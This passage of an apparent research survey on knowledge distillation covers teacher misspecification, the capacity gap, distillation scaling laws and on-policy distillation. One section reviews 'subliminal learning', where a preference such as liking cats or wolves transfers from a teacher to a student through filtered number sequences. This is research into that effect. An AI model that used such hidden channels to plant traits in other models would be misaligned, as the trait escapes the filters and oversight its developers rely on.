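Exaggeration is harmful when the teacher has not yet learned something useful. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one ResNet-56 teacher that classified every CIFAR-100 training image correctly and another that classified only half of them correctly. Distillation on the full dataset helped the first teacher's student and hurt the second's. Switching from soft to hard labels midway through training had the opposite effect on each student. This may explain why self-distillation often fails on ImageNet, where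 a ResNet-18 teacher classifies only 78% of its training images correctly.

### When is a closer copy worse?

Three distances matter here: from student to teacher, from teacher to truth and from student to truth. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, track all three and give an identity that connects them. If $f_*$ is the true function, $f_T$ the teacher and $f_S$ the student, then

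$$\mathbb{E}(f_*-f_S)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f_*-f_T)^2 + \mathbb{E}(f_T-f_S)^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_*-f_T)(f_S-f_T)\big]$$

Suppose the true value is 1 and the teacher predicts 0.6, for a squared error of 0.16. Students that predict 0.8 and 0.4 are equally far from the teacher, but their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36. The last term of the identity accounts for the difference. It is large when the student tends to deviate from the teacher in the direction of the truth, and in that case copying the teacher more closely would make the student worse. This happens, for example, when a student fits wrong labels less than its teacher does.

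Hara and Hino's theorem concerns a different failure, in which the student copies the teacher well but still does badly at the task. The true function, the teacher and the student are all networks with one hidden layer, but the true function also depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. For very high-dimensional inputs, the whole course of training can be described by a few averages, called order parameters, such as the correlation between the teacher's hidden units and the student's. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor doesn't affect training or the distance between student and teacher, but always increases the student's distance from the true function. The increase is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units in the true function.

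The first half of this result follows almost directly from how the model is set up. The missing factor never enters the teacher's outputs, so it can't influence a student that learns only from them. The second half shows how misleading the distillation loss can be. In calculations with 12 hidden units and the strongest missing factor, the student's error on the task exceeded its distance from the teacher by about 0.27. Larger students copied the teacher more closely, with that distance falling from 0.34 for the smallest to about 0.09 for large ones, but the gap of 0.27 barely narrowed. The theorem shows only that closer copying may not help, not that it makes a student worse.

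### Traits hidden in number sequences

A student can also learn more than its training data seem to contain. Ojha and colleagues had found that distillation passes on properties besides task performance, such as a teacher's invariance to colour changes. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a much stranger case in *Subliminal learning* (2025).

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researcher instructs a language model, the teacher, to love cats and asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy of the model, the student, then trains on the remaining answers without the instruction. The student says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o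 and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when teacher and student came from independently initialised models.

A second experiment uses no language. A small network has ten outputs for the ten MNIST digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then trains on images of random noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Its training includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 random starts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The student still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing.

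This is possible because all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers. In a minimal example, one shared weight starts at 1, the digit score is 2 times that weight, and the extra output is 3 times it. Training on digits raises the teacher's shared weight to 1.1, which changes its extra output from 3 to 3.3. A student that starts at 1 can match 3.3 only by raising its shared weight to 1.1, which also raises its digit score from 2 to 2.2.

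### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. The teacher and student start with the same weights $w_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step $\delta$ on any loss $L_T$, and the student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Under these conditions, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's.

For squared error, a first-order calculation shows why. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the matched outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about $J\delta$, so the student's step, with step size $\eta$, is about $\eta J^\top J\delta$. Its inner product with the teacher's step is

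$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The teacher's step was $\delta = -\eta_T \nabla L_T(w_0)$, so the student's step changes the loss $L_T$ by about $-(\eta/\eta_T)\|J\delta\|^2$. The student gets better at the teacher's task unless $J\delta = 0$, that is, unless the teacher's step left the matched outputs unchanged to first order.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same structure for the MNIST network, under the simplifying assumption that the teacher trains for only one step on one image. In the paper's formula, the number of extra outputs limits how much information about the digits can pass to the student, and its experimental results are consistent with this.

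The theorem covers very little of what happens in practice. It gives the direction of a single step but not the size of the effect, and does not cover training over many steps. It concerns the loss the teacher trained on, so it applies to a question about favourite animals only if that loss measured the same preference. In the number experiment, the teacher usually has an instruction in its prompt rather than changed weights, so there is no teacher step $\delta$. The student also learns from sampled and filtered text instead of the teacher's full outputs. The theorem also does not apply to a teacher and student that start with different weights.

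Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment survives over many steps. On an average of 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed in a direction that also improved digit recognition. It was almost perpendicular to the gradient for digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But when they removed this small overlap at each step where it was positive, the student recognised only 10% of digits, even though it matched the extra outputs just as well. So the theorem's mechanism seems to operate throughout training in this small network, although nobody has proved that it must.

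Stanton and colleagues started some ResNet-20 students from the teacher's initial weights and others from a different random start. The two groups agreed with the teacher on almost the same share of test images, 77.1% and 77.2% respectively. This does not contradict the theorem, because both teacher and student took many training steps.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the role of starting weights most directly, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and varied the random starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the text collection, the model size and the architecture. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows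 how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and by how much it exceeded its own control in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median increase in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
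| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random start, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different random start, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Every condition produced far more such runs than chance would. Pythia models that differed in both random start and data order produced 5,010, while chance would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty. But transfer between different models was usually much weaker. The medians also leave out the runs that did not exceed every control. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

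Tang, Anand and Paulo also had students learn from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written. The preference then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This channel is less hidden, because the teacher gives animal names a probability even where the text mentions none. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the transfer between two Pythia models of different sizes remained.

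The number experiment doesn't have this channel, so something in the numbers must carry the preference. In Pythia, part of the signal is how often each number appears. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These still produced 40–92% of the transfer within the same model, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. A different model might also respond to a shift in number frequencies, though the researchers did not show that this explains transfer between models.

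### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B rises with the rank and then falls. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

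The effect also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, the same student mentioned wolves in only 13% of answers when the test left out the default system prompt, which names the model as Qwen. For other animals, switching off the LoRA correction at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

These results show that the effect is fragile in the models tested, but the paper's title overstates them. The MNIST students show transfer when all their weights are trained, without LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with plain SGD. They needed a much higher learning rate for SGD than for Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, so a failure to find transfer may reflect the training settings. Two studies of Llama 3.1 suggest the same. Both used LoRA, but Nief and colleagues found no transfer, while *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic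 Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that students of instructed teachers named the target animal almost every time.

### Accidental or meaningful connections

Hadley and Gultepe asked why a model's preference for owls should affect the numbers it generates. The model might have learned a meaningful association, such as one between cats and the number nine, or the connection might be an accident of its weights. To find out, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

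This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait, but Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that it does not prove that nothing else can. They also suggest that the mapping from traits to numbers is close to random, so similar traits need not produce similar data.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the student's preference for each of 30 related traits, such as colours. In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% a trait from the same group did. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Related traits also tended to shift the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways. Emerald and green evidently share much of their link to particular numbers, though that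 link may still be accidental. All the teachers and students started from the same model, so the results don't show whether different models have such links in common.

The MNIST and language experiments may not have the same mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a network's internal activations. The paper also reports that an MNIST student stayed near 10% accuracy when it could change only its bias terms, the closest equivalent to a steering vector.

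### A sufficient condition read as a necessary one

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher have the same starting weights, the student's first step does not point away from the teacher's. This does not imply that different starting weights prevent transfer. Yet Hadley and Gultepe conclude from Cloud and colleagues' account that shared initialisation is required, and Li and colleagues call it a strict prerequisite. Their reading is understandable, because Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between independently initialised models. But those results cover only the pairs they tested, and the theorem does not extend them to other pairs.

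Without a shared start, transfer is still possible but no longer guaranteed, as the minimal example shows. Suppose the student's extra output is 2 times its shared weight, instead of 3 times as in the teacher. This output starts at 2 and has to reach 3.3, so the shared weight rises and the digit score improves, even though the two networks started with different weights. If the student's multiplier were −3, the shared weight would fall at first and the digit score would get worse.

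The phrase "shared initialisation" is also confusing, because the theorem requires teacher and student to be identical just before the teacher learns the trait, which for a language model is after pretraining. Two Pythia models with the same random start but a different data order do not meet this condition, and the median transfer between them was about a sixth of that within the same model. In OLMo, sharing the random start helped transfer no more than sharing the pretraining text.

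The example also suggests why starting weights seem to matter more on MNIST than in language. Training raised the teacher's extra output by 0.3, which pushes the student's shared weight up if the student's multiplier is positive and down if it is negative. If the multipliers are independent, random and centred on zero, these pushes cancel on average. Two language models that have learned to predict similar text are no longer independent, so a change in one model's outputs may push the other in a consistent direction.

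## Why can a better teacher produce a worse student?

More accurate teachers often produce more accurate students up to a point, after which students get worse as their teachers improve. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The name implies that the student is too small to copy such a capable model, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed.

### The first reports

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with wider and wider teachers of the same depth. When trained on labels alone, the student had an error rate of 8.75%. The table gives averages over five runs.

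| Teacher's width | Teacher's error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 8.18 |
| 2 | 6.27 | 7.61 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 7.68 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 7.73 |
| 8 | 4.41 | 8.03 |

The middle three teachers are too close to rank, because results varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs, but the widest teacher clearly produced a worse student. On ImageNet, every teacher made the student worse. A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 30.2% when trained on labels alone, and 30.6%, 30.8% and 31.0% with teachers of 18, 34 and 50 layers. Stopping distillation partway and finishing on labels lowered the error to 29.0–29.5%, better than training on labels alone, though the smallest teacher still gave the best result.

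Cho and Hariharan blame the student's limited capacity, because students disagreed more often with larger teachers. But their CIFAR-10 figures only partly support this explanation. The student in the table disagreed with both the width-3 and width-8 teachers on 1.7% of training images, while its disagreement on test images rose from 6.3% to 7.0%. If the student were too small to copy the larger teacher, disagreement should have risen on the training images too. It did rise there for a deeper student, but only from 0.23% to 0.31%.

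A teacher's size also can't be the whole cause, since the same network can be a better teacher after less training. Cho and Hariharan cut the training of their largest DenseNet teacher from 200 passes through the data to 50. The teacher's error rose from 4.3% to 5.4%, while the student's fell from 8.8% to 8.0%. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) compared five teachers trained on CIFAR-100 for 40 to 200 passes, and the best teacher was the one that stopped after 80. Ji and Zhu suggest that networks learn the coarse shape of a function first, which makes a half-trained teacher a simpler target.

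Other researchers blame the form of the teacher's outputs. *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation* (2020) attributes the problem to the teacher's confidence, which is hard for a student to match and, according to the paper, of no use to it. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that larger teachers give the wrong classes more similar probabilities, and that enlarging the differences between these probabilities improved the students of large teachers. If confidence were the main problem, a high temperature should help, because it softens the teacher's outputs. Cho and Hariharan raised the temperature to 20 on ImageNet, but larger teachers still produced worse students under full distillation. When they also stopped distillation early, teachers with 18 and 50 layers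 produced equally good students.

### Intermediate teachers

*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) reports the same rise and fall in student accuracy as the teacher grows, this time with plain convolutional networks. Its remedy is to distil the teacher into a medium-sized assistant, which then teaches the student.

| Student and dataset | Accuracy with labels (%) | Points added by large teacher | Points added by assistant |
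|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 70.16 | 2.41 | 3.35 |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 41.09 | 3.48 | 3.83 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 65.20 | 1.40 | 2.16 |

Students of the assistant always did better than students of the large teacher, but by less than one point. These gains are also differences between the best test accuracies from 120 trials with different settings, so gains of 0.3 or 0.4 points are hard to trust. When Cho and Hariharan tried the same idea on CIFAR-10, the student of an assistant had an error rate of 7.99%, compared with 8.03% for a student of the large teacher. Training the medium-sized network on labels instead, then using it as the teacher, gave a student error rate of 7.68%.

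Mirzadeh and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They bound the error of each distillation step and assume that a student learns faster with more data when the model teaching it is closer to it in capacity. The bound is then lower for distilling through an assistant of intermediate capacity than for distilling directly from the teacher. They acknowledge that they compare upper bounds rather than actual errors, and only in the limit of large datasets, so the argument doesn't prove that an assistant helps.

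### A rule for choosing the teacher

If there is a best teacher for each student, developers would like to know its size in advance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for a rule with four GPT-2 models and six Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each student size, they found the teacher that gave the best student. With sizes in millions of parameters, the best fit was

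$$\text{teacher} \approx 2.498 \times \text{student} - 11.5$$

or about two and a half times the size of the student. The points lie almost exactly on the line ($R^2 = 0.996$).

However, Zhang and colleagues made each student by pruning its own teacher, which means deleting the weights that seemed to matter least. To reach a given student size, they had to delete a larger share of the weights from a larger teacher. The decline with very large teachers could come from this heavier pruning and not from distillation. In a larger test, a student with 3 billion parameters scored 28.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when it was pruned and distilled from LLaMA2-7B, and 26.8% when it came from the 13-billion-parameter version. This fits the rule, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

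### A scaling law for distillation

The most extensive study of the question, by Busbridge and colleagues, describes the teacher by its loss instead of its size. The loss is the cross-entropy on held-out text, so lower is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 10%. The models in the study trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text the teacher had not seen in training.

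The study combined three sets of experiments. The first fixed six teachers and varied the student's size and data within several computing budgets, to measure how both affect the student. The second fixed four students and varied the teacher's size and data, to find out whether these matter separately. The third paired ten teachers with students of five sizes trained for different lengths of time. It shows the capacity gap most clearly, because students first improved and then got worse as their teachers improved.

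The formula they fitted to 697 training runs predicts the student's loss $L_S$ from the teacher's loss $L_T$, the student's number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The first term is the loss of a perfect copy. Everything after it is the cost of copying imperfectly, which is a product of three factors:

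- The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, as in ordinary scaling laws.
- The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.
- The factor in the middle compares the teacher with $\tilde L_S$, the loss that the same student would reach by training on labels with the same amount of text. It is close to 1 when the teacher is much stronger than the student, and close to 0 when the teacher is weak enough to copy almost perfectly. The constant $d_1$ sets where the change happens, and $f_1$ sets how sharp it is.

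Label training has its own fitted law, which supplies $\tilde L_S$:

$$\tilde L_S = E + \left(\frac{A_0}{N^{\alpha_0}}+\frac{B_0}{D^{\beta_0}}\right)^{\gamma_0}$$

With the published coefficients, a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion tokens would reach a loss of 2.48 on labels. With different teachers, the formula gives:

| Teacher's loss | Cost of imperfect copying | Student's loss |
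|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.8 | 0.70 | 2.50 |

Lowering the teacher's loss from 2.2 to 2.0 improves the student's target by 0.20, but the loss added by imperfect copying grows by 0.22, so the student's loss rises by 0.02. With a teacher whose loss is 1.8, the student would do worse than if it were trained on labels.

### What kind of law is it?

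The law is a fitted curve, and nobody has derived it from a theory of how networks learn. Busbridge and colleagues chose its form so that a student with unlimited capacity and data matches its teacher, a useless teacher produces a useless student, and a teacher that is too good makes the student worse. The capacity gap is therefore an assumption of the formula, and the evidence for it comes from the measured losses.

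The formula predicts a student's loss with an error of about 1% or less, even for stronger models than those used to fit it. But at a loss of 2.5, a 1% error is 0.025, about as large as the differences between the best teachers in the table. The formula is therefore more reliable for estimating the overall level of a student's loss than for picking the best teacher.

The formula also implies that a student can never have a lower loss than its teacher, because every factor in the second term is positive. But the researchers observed that some students larger than their teachers did outperform them, before further training brought the students' loss back towards the teacher's.

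A main finding is that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students. All the teachers had the same kind of architecture and trained on the same collection of text, so the finding may not hold for teachers that differ in these ways. It explains why Zhang and colleagues could find a rule based on size, because size determines loss when developers train each teacher with the most efficient balance of parameters and data.

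Worse teacher probabilities can't explain every capacity gap. Menon and colleagues' deeper image teachers were more accurate but gave worse probabilities. The language models showed a capacity gap even though their loss, which measures the quality of their probabilities, was improving, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on average.

### Comparing the costs

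Training on labels takes longer to match distillation when the student is larger, but a larger student also needs a better teacher to benefit from distillation at all. In the experiments with 20 tokens per parameter, every teacher helped the 198-million-parameter student, but only the teachers trained with the largest budget helped the 1.82-billion-parameter student.

Whether distillation is worth its cost depends on which costs the developer counts. If $F(N)$ is the number of operations that a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, the total is

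$$3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

where $S$ stands for student and $T$ for teacher. The terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. Training costs three times as much per token as running a model, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the prediction itself.

Suppose a 3-billion-parameter student learns from 30 billion tokens, and its 6-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 200 billion. With the common approximation $F(N) \approx 2N$ (Busbridge and colleagues use a more precise count), the laws give the student a loss of 2.15. The table compares this with the loss of a student of the same size trained on labels with the same amount of computation.

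| Costs counted | Operations | Tokens of label training for the same cost | Loss with labels | Loss with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 30 billion | 2.22 | 2.15 |
| Also running the teacher | $9.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 50 billion | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Also training the teacher | $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 450 billion | 2.03 | 2.15 |

If the teacher already exists, distillation is better, though the margin in the second row is no larger than the law's typical error. Training on labels is far better if the developer has to train the teacher for this student alone. By the same formulas, the developer would have to use the teacher for between 25 and 30 such students to justify training it.

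The best teacher also depends on how compute is counted. A teacher that must process a lot of text for its students should be small, so that it takes less compute to run, and trained for a long time. Storing its outputs avoids running it again for each student, but the full probabilities for 2 trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities for each token raised the student's loss by 0.11. Mixing in hard labels with a weight of 0.3 brought the loss back to within 0.01 of its original value.

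### A gap that can be proved

The closest thing to a derivation is a calculation in the appendix to the scaling-law paper. The target is a weighted sum of basic functions, such as waves of different frequencies. The teacher can use the first $m$ of them and the student only the first $n$. Both have unlimited data, but the length of each model's weight vector is limited.

Suppose the target has weights 4 and 3 on two functions, the student can use only the first, and neither model's weight vector may be longer than 4. A teacher that also has only the first function learns $(4, 0)$, so its error, the distance to the target, is 3. Its student copies it exactly and has the same error. A larger teacher can use both functions, but $(4, 3)$ has length 5, so its best option is to shrink both weights to $(3.2, 2.4)$, which reduces its error to 1. Its student can copy only the 3.2, which gives an error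 of 3.10.

The larger teacher gives up some accuracy on the function the student can learn to learn one the student can't. Busbridge and colleagues prove that, as $m$ grows, the student's error never increases while $m$ is below $n$ and never decreases after that.

The proof depends on the limit on the teacher's weights. Without it, the larger teacher would learn $(4, 3)$, the student would copy the 4, and there would be no gap. So extra functions that the student can't represent harm it only if learning them makes the teacher less accurate on the functions the student can represent. Large networks have limits of some kind, but nobody has shown that they trade accuracy on easy patterns for accuracy on hard ones in this way.

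A second demonstration uses small networks and an artificial task. The input is a row of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a pointer to one of them. If the pointer is on a 0, the answer is its position. Otherwise, the answer is the position of another digit with the same value, which is harder to learn. As the teachers got wider, a student with 256 units in each hidden layer first improved and then got worse. The same happened when the teacher's width stayed at 512 and only its training data increased. According to Busbridge and colleagues, the effect needs a task with both easy and hard parts, which agrees with the calculation, although no theorem covers these networks.

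### Does patient training keep paying off?

The finding that label training catches up seems to contradict a well-known paper on image recognition, *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2022). According to Busbridge and colleagues, the paper showed that distillation works best when it continues for very many passes through the data. "Consistent" in the title means that the teacher and student see exactly the same version of each image, including any random cropping.

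Busbridge and colleagues reply that their setting is automatically consistent because they don't alter the text. They agree that students improve with longer distillation, but in their experiments label training improved too. With enough text, it did better than distillation, except when the teacher was the ideal one for that student and the two methods tied. They say they don't know what causes the difference and suggest several possibilities, including the number of classes, the architectures and the amount of repeated data.

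Repetition seems the most likely of these. "Longer training" meant more passes over the same images in one study and mostly new text in the other. A label-trained network that sees the same images hundreds of times runs out of new information and may overfit, whereas new text keeps providing more. Lanzillotta and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since distillation helped most when the student had little data. If this is right, the two papers don't conflict. Training language models for many passes over a small collection of text, with and without a teacher, would test this directly.

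Xie and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same limit in certain simple models, but for language models the claim that they tie rests on extrapolation. Busbridge and colleagues checked numerically that their two laws agree for unlimited data and an ideal teacher, but they stress that they imposed this agreement by hand and that it holds only for certain values of the coefficients.

### Later evidence from language models

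The scaling law covers only pretraining, in which a student learns from ordinary text, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This restriction matters because developers now often distill after pretraining. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

Here the gap appears in some studies and not in others. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters did noticeably worse with a teacher of 14 billion than with one of 4 billion. Adjusting the weight of the teacher's signal at each step made the larger teacher the better one, so the gap in this case depended on the training method as well as the two models. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), teachers of the same two sizes gave similar results for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, so the extra computation for the larger teacher was wasted.

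*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives fitted laws for this kind of training. The laws predicted the results for the largest student and teacher, which were not used in the fit, to within 0.7 accuracy points for one method and 0.4 for another. Adding the teacher's test score to the model sizes halved the prediction error. This partly agrees with the pretraining law, in which the teacher's performance matters but its size doesn't. Size alone is a poor predictor because an undertrained teacher scores below the trend for its size.

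The evidence is less clear for students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses a sensible test. If capacity is the problem, the weaker teacher should be better for the smallest students, and its advantage should shrink or reverse as students get larger. This pattern appeared on some tasks but not others.

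A larger teacher can also pass on a smaller share of its advantage and still be the better choice. *Rec-Distill* (2026) reports this for recommendation systems, where a teacher with 24 billion parameters transferred a smaller share of its gain than one with 7 billion but still improved the student. None of these studies repeats the pretraining experiments, so none independently replicates the original law.

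### What a theorem would have to bound

Let $R$ be the expected loss on new data and $\mathcal{A}(T)$ the student that a given training method produces from $n$ outputs of a teacher $T$. To prove a capacity gap, one would need two teachers with $R(T_2) < R(T_1)$ and a positive $\Delta$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\mathcal{A}(T_2)) - \mathbb{E}\,R(\mathcal{A}(T_1)) \ge \Delta$$

Proving that a better teacher can produce a worse student requires a lower bound on the loss of the better teacher's student and an upper bound on the loss of the weaker teacher's student. Mirzadeh and colleagues have only upper bounds. The calculation with basic functions needs no bounds because it computes both losses exactly, but it leaves out finite data and the training process.

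For real networks, the hard part is proving the lower bound. The student's success with the weaker teacher shows that its architecture can represent a good solution. The proof would have to show that training on the better teacher's outputs doesn't find a solution that good. The early-stopped teachers suggest that limited capacity alone can't guarantee this, so the bound would need a measure of how hard a teacher's outputs are for a particular student to learn. One candidate is supervision complexity, which Harutyunyan and colleagues have studied for kernel classifiers.

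The theorem should also predict where the decline begins. In the fitted law, that point depends on the student's size and how much text it is trained on, and the constants come from experiments. A derivation would have to calculate the point from properties of the data and the two models that a developer can measure before training the student.

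## Should a language model learn from its teacher's text or from its own?

The classifiers in most of the theorems so far answer each input separately. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A student's mistakes therefore change its later inputs, and a student trained only on its teacher's text may not have been trained on inputs like these. On-policy distillation tries to solve this by training the student on text it writes itself.

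### How errors compound

Suppose a student picks a wrong token once in every 1,000 when it continues its teacher's text. If it always recovers immediately from a mistake, its own 1,000-token answer contains one wrong token on average. If its first mistake leads it into unfamiliar text and every later token is wrong, the average is 368. For answers short enough that a mistake is unlikely, doubling the length doubles the average number of wrong tokens in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second.

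Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. A year later, with Gordon, they published DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

More recent theory weakens the argument. Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that errors need not compound if the student trains on the expert's text with the usual cross-entropy loss. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, take this result as their starting point. Let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the student's and teacher's distributions over whole answers, and let $D^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they don't overlap.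 If the teacher is one of $M$ possible students, then training on $n$ of its answers gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2(P_S, P_T) \le C\,\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the answers doesn't appear. Summing the cross-entropy over an answer's tokens gives the negative log-probability of the whole answer, so training directly fits the distribution over whole answers. Longer answers also contain more tokens to learn from, which roughly offsets the extra chances for error.

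Foster and colleagues also showed that access to the expert during training cannot improve this rate in the worst case. So compounding errors alone don't justify on-policy distillation when the student can represent the teacher exactly and the aim is to copy it.

### On-policy distillation step by step

The student generates an answer to a prompt by sampling each token from its own probabilities. The teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, given the student's preceding tokens. A loss compares the two models' probabilities at each position, gradient descent updates the student, and the updated student generates new answers.

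Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe three levels of feedback. The loss can compare the models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, for only the $k$ tokens that the student considers most likely, or for only the token $y_t$ that the student wrote. If $p_t$ is the student's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t$ the teacher's, the loss for the last version is

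$$\log p_t(y_t) - \log q_t(y_t)$$

Suppose the student gave the token it wrote a probability of 0.4. If the teacher gives that token 0.1, the loss is 1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the loss is −0.69, and training makes it more likely. Averaged over the tokens the student might have written, this loss equals the full reverse KL, but it requires only one number from the teacher per position.

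The reverse KL between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the reverse KLs at each position, averaged over the student's text. The forward KL is the corresponding sum of forward KLs, averaged over the teacher's text. Developers therefore usually pair reverse KL with the student's text and forward KL with the teacher's, but they can compute either divergence token by token on either text. Most implementations also treat the student's text as fixed when computing the gradient, which ignores how changing one token would alter the text after it.

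Li and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation after pretraining. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, cite work in which the method matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with a tenth of the computation. Developers who use it generally rely on three working principles: a student learns more from its own text than from its teacher's, reverse KL suits small students, and richer feedback from the teacher helps.

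### Does reverse KL suit a small student?

A small student can't reproduce everything its teacher might write. Under forward KL, it spreads its probability widely to cover all the likely answers, and sometimes writes text the teacher never would. Under reverse KL, it can concentrate on a few good answers and ignore the rest.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved part of this by comparing the entropy, or spread, of the two models' predictions. At any local minimum of the forward KL, averaged over the training contexts,

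$$\mathrm{Ent}(\text{student}) = \mathrm{Ent}(\text{teacher}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

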